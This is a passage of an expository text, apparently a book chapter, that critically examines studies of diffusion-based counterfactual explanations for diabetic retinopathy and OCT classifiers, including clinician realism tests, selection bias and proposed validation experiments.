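Boreiko and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Saliency methods often failed to highlight the diseased areas reliably, and robust classifiers lost more accuracy than the researchers considered acceptable in a clinic, so they averaged an ordinary and a robust classifier and generated explanations for the combined output. If the average is taken over probabilities, invisible noise that pushes the ordinary classifier to 100% raises the average only to 50% while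 the robust one stays at 0%. The average can reach 99% only if the robust classifier gives at least 98%, so fooling the ordinary one is not enough. If the hospital also uses the average for its diagnoses, the picture explains the classifier in use, but it does not show that the ordinary classifier relies on the visible signs.

Ilanchezian and colleagues replaced the pixel search with the guided diffusion method in 2023. The journal version, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), added a test of whether the changes are medically meaningful. The researchers used 92,745 photographs of the retina (fundus images) from 27,926 people in a screening programme. They also used 96,441 cross-sectional optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, labelled as normal or as one of three conditions. They kept all images of one person in the same part of the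 data, so the classifiers could not score well by recognising an eye from training.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus, two classes | Accuracy | 92.39 | 90.03 |
| Fundus, two classes | Balanced accuracy | 80.67 | 74.35 |
| Fundus, five stages | Accuracy | 86.65 | 83.69 |
| OCT, four classes | Accuracy | 96.35 | 95.03 |
| OCT, four classes | Balanced accuracy | 95.87 | 93.29 |

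In the two-class task, "diseased" means at least moderate retinopathy, and mild cases count as normal. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two groups, is more informative here than plain accuracy because 89.5% of the test photographs are normal, so always answering "normal" would give an accuracy of 89.5%. If both figures describe the full test set, we can calculate that the ordinary classifier, which is the one the counterfactuals explain, detects about 66% of the diseased eyes and misses roughly a third, while the robust one detects about 55%.

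### What the clinicians judged

In the realism test, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers had up to 20 seconds to find the generated image among three of the same class. They easily picked out the sparse edits, but they identified the fundus photographs made with the diffusion method 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Edits that turned a diseased eye into a healthy one were easier to recognise than those that added disease. The researchers suspect that the diffusion model smooths the image when it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces. The OCT scans were also less convincing. Ophthalmologists did better than chance in every category and recognised the "normal" edits 66.7% of the time. These edits filled cavities with plausible tissue but did not restore the thickness of the retinal layers.

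In the second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated fundus photographs as healthy or as diseased enough to refer to a specialist. Half of the generated images showed healthy eyes with disease added, and half showed diseased eyes with disease removed. The ophthalmologists' answers matched the label for 81% of the real images and the target class for 78% of the generated ones (p = 0.6). Ilanchezian and colleagues conclude that the edits contain clinically meaningful changes.

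The conclusion is reasonable for these 20 edits, but the result is weak evidence about the method's typical output. The researchers began with 200 photographs and dropped every case in which the classifier had misjudged the original or gave the target class a probability of 50% or less, which left 158. For the grading test, they chose only edits that more than five participants had taken for real in the first test. One of the graders was also an author.

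The similarity of 81% and 78% is also less certain than it looks. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.65. With 81% on real images, that range corresponds to 64% to 88% on generated ones, so the test could have missed a substantial drop. The paper also describes the real diseased images as mostly mild or moderate, although its two-class task counts mild disease as normal. If some of these images showed mild disease, the correct answer for them is debatable, and 81% may be too low a standard of comparison.

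### Realistic signs and the classifier's signs

Both tests assess only the picture, so a picture can pass them without revealing what the classifier used. Suppose that one clinic examines mostly advanced cases and its camera leaves a faint tint at the edge of each photograph. A classifier could learn to rely partly on the tint. When the program edits a healthy eye towards "diseased", the guide and the diffusion model draw small haemorrhages, because both learned from many diseased eyes, while an inconspicuous change of tint raises the classifier's score. Ophthalmologists would rightly find the picture realistic and grade it as diseased, but they would not notice the tint.

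The study's results suggest that the diffusion model contributes much of the content. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used only the ordinary classifier's gradient, edits from healthy to diseased produced barely noticeable lesions, but edits from diseased to healthy did remove lesions. Because the gradient had so little effect in the first case, the diffusion model probably did most of the removal in the second. An image in which lesions disappear is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on them.

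Missing features are just as hard to interpret. With five stages of disease, the edits towards the two most advanced stages usually showed only a few scattered haemorrhages, without the large bleeds or laser scars typical of those stages, and the classifier's probability for these stages stayed below 25%. The researchers suggest that the diffusion model had seen too few examples, but also that the classifier may never have used these signs. For the OCT scans, they suspect that the classifier learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness. Either the diffusion model or the classifier could be the reason the edits did not restore the layers.

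Tests on real images could distinguish between these explanations. A specialist could mark the haemorrhages in a set of diseased photographs, and a program could cover them with the surrounding colour and run the ordinary classifier again. Covering equally large areas of healthy tissue would serve as the control. If the probability of disease falls only when the haemorrhages are covered, the classifier relies on them. For the OCT scans, a developer could compare the classifier's output on real scans with similar texture but different thickness. Testing for a shortcut such as the tint would require running the same classifier on photographs of the same eyes from two cameras.

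### Whether the pictures help people

The evidence that counterfactuals help people find faults consists mainly of successful cases, in which researchers noticed text or cages in the edits and traced them to the training data. In the user studies of natural images described earlier, volunteers judged only how the edits looked and didn't have to find faults. The search by Neuhaus and colleagues, which took 45 seconds per class, gives the best idea of the work involved, but it used pictures of internal features instead of counterfactuals and had no comparison group. The repair scores of Bender and colleagues measure how much a classifier improves, not what a person learns from the pictures.

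A direct test would give developers a classifier with a planted shortcut. One group would see counterfactuals, another saliency maps, and a third only the training images. Researchers would measure the share of each group that names the shortcut and the number of false suspicions. The third group is important because someone who only browsed the Granny Smith pictures might also have noticed the watermarks.

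The 2025 retinal study proposes using counterfactuals to educate patients, train doctors, check for shortcuts such as hospital logos, and support uncertain diagnoses. Its experiments show that specialists can mistake selected images for real ones and can grade them, which is useful for training material. They do not test whether counterfactuals help anyone diagnose better. Speed is also an obstacle in a clinic, since each image took 1.14 minutes to generate on an A40 graphics processor.

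The researchers suggest using generated pictures in patient education, to show patients how their retina might look with good or poor control of blood sugar. Such pictures can illustrate retinopathy, but they are not forecasts for the patient, because the method learned to tell photographs of healthy retinas from photographs of diseased ones, not how one eye changes over the years.

A trial of decision support would have clinicians diagnose comparable cases with and without counterfactuals, and would need to include cases the classifier gets wrong. The method can convincingly make a healthy retina look diseased or a diseased one look healthy, so the pictures may persuade clinicians of either diagnosis. If a classifier that misses a third of diseased eyes calls one of those eyes healthy, a realistic picture of how it would look with disease could make the clinician more confident that it is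 healthy.
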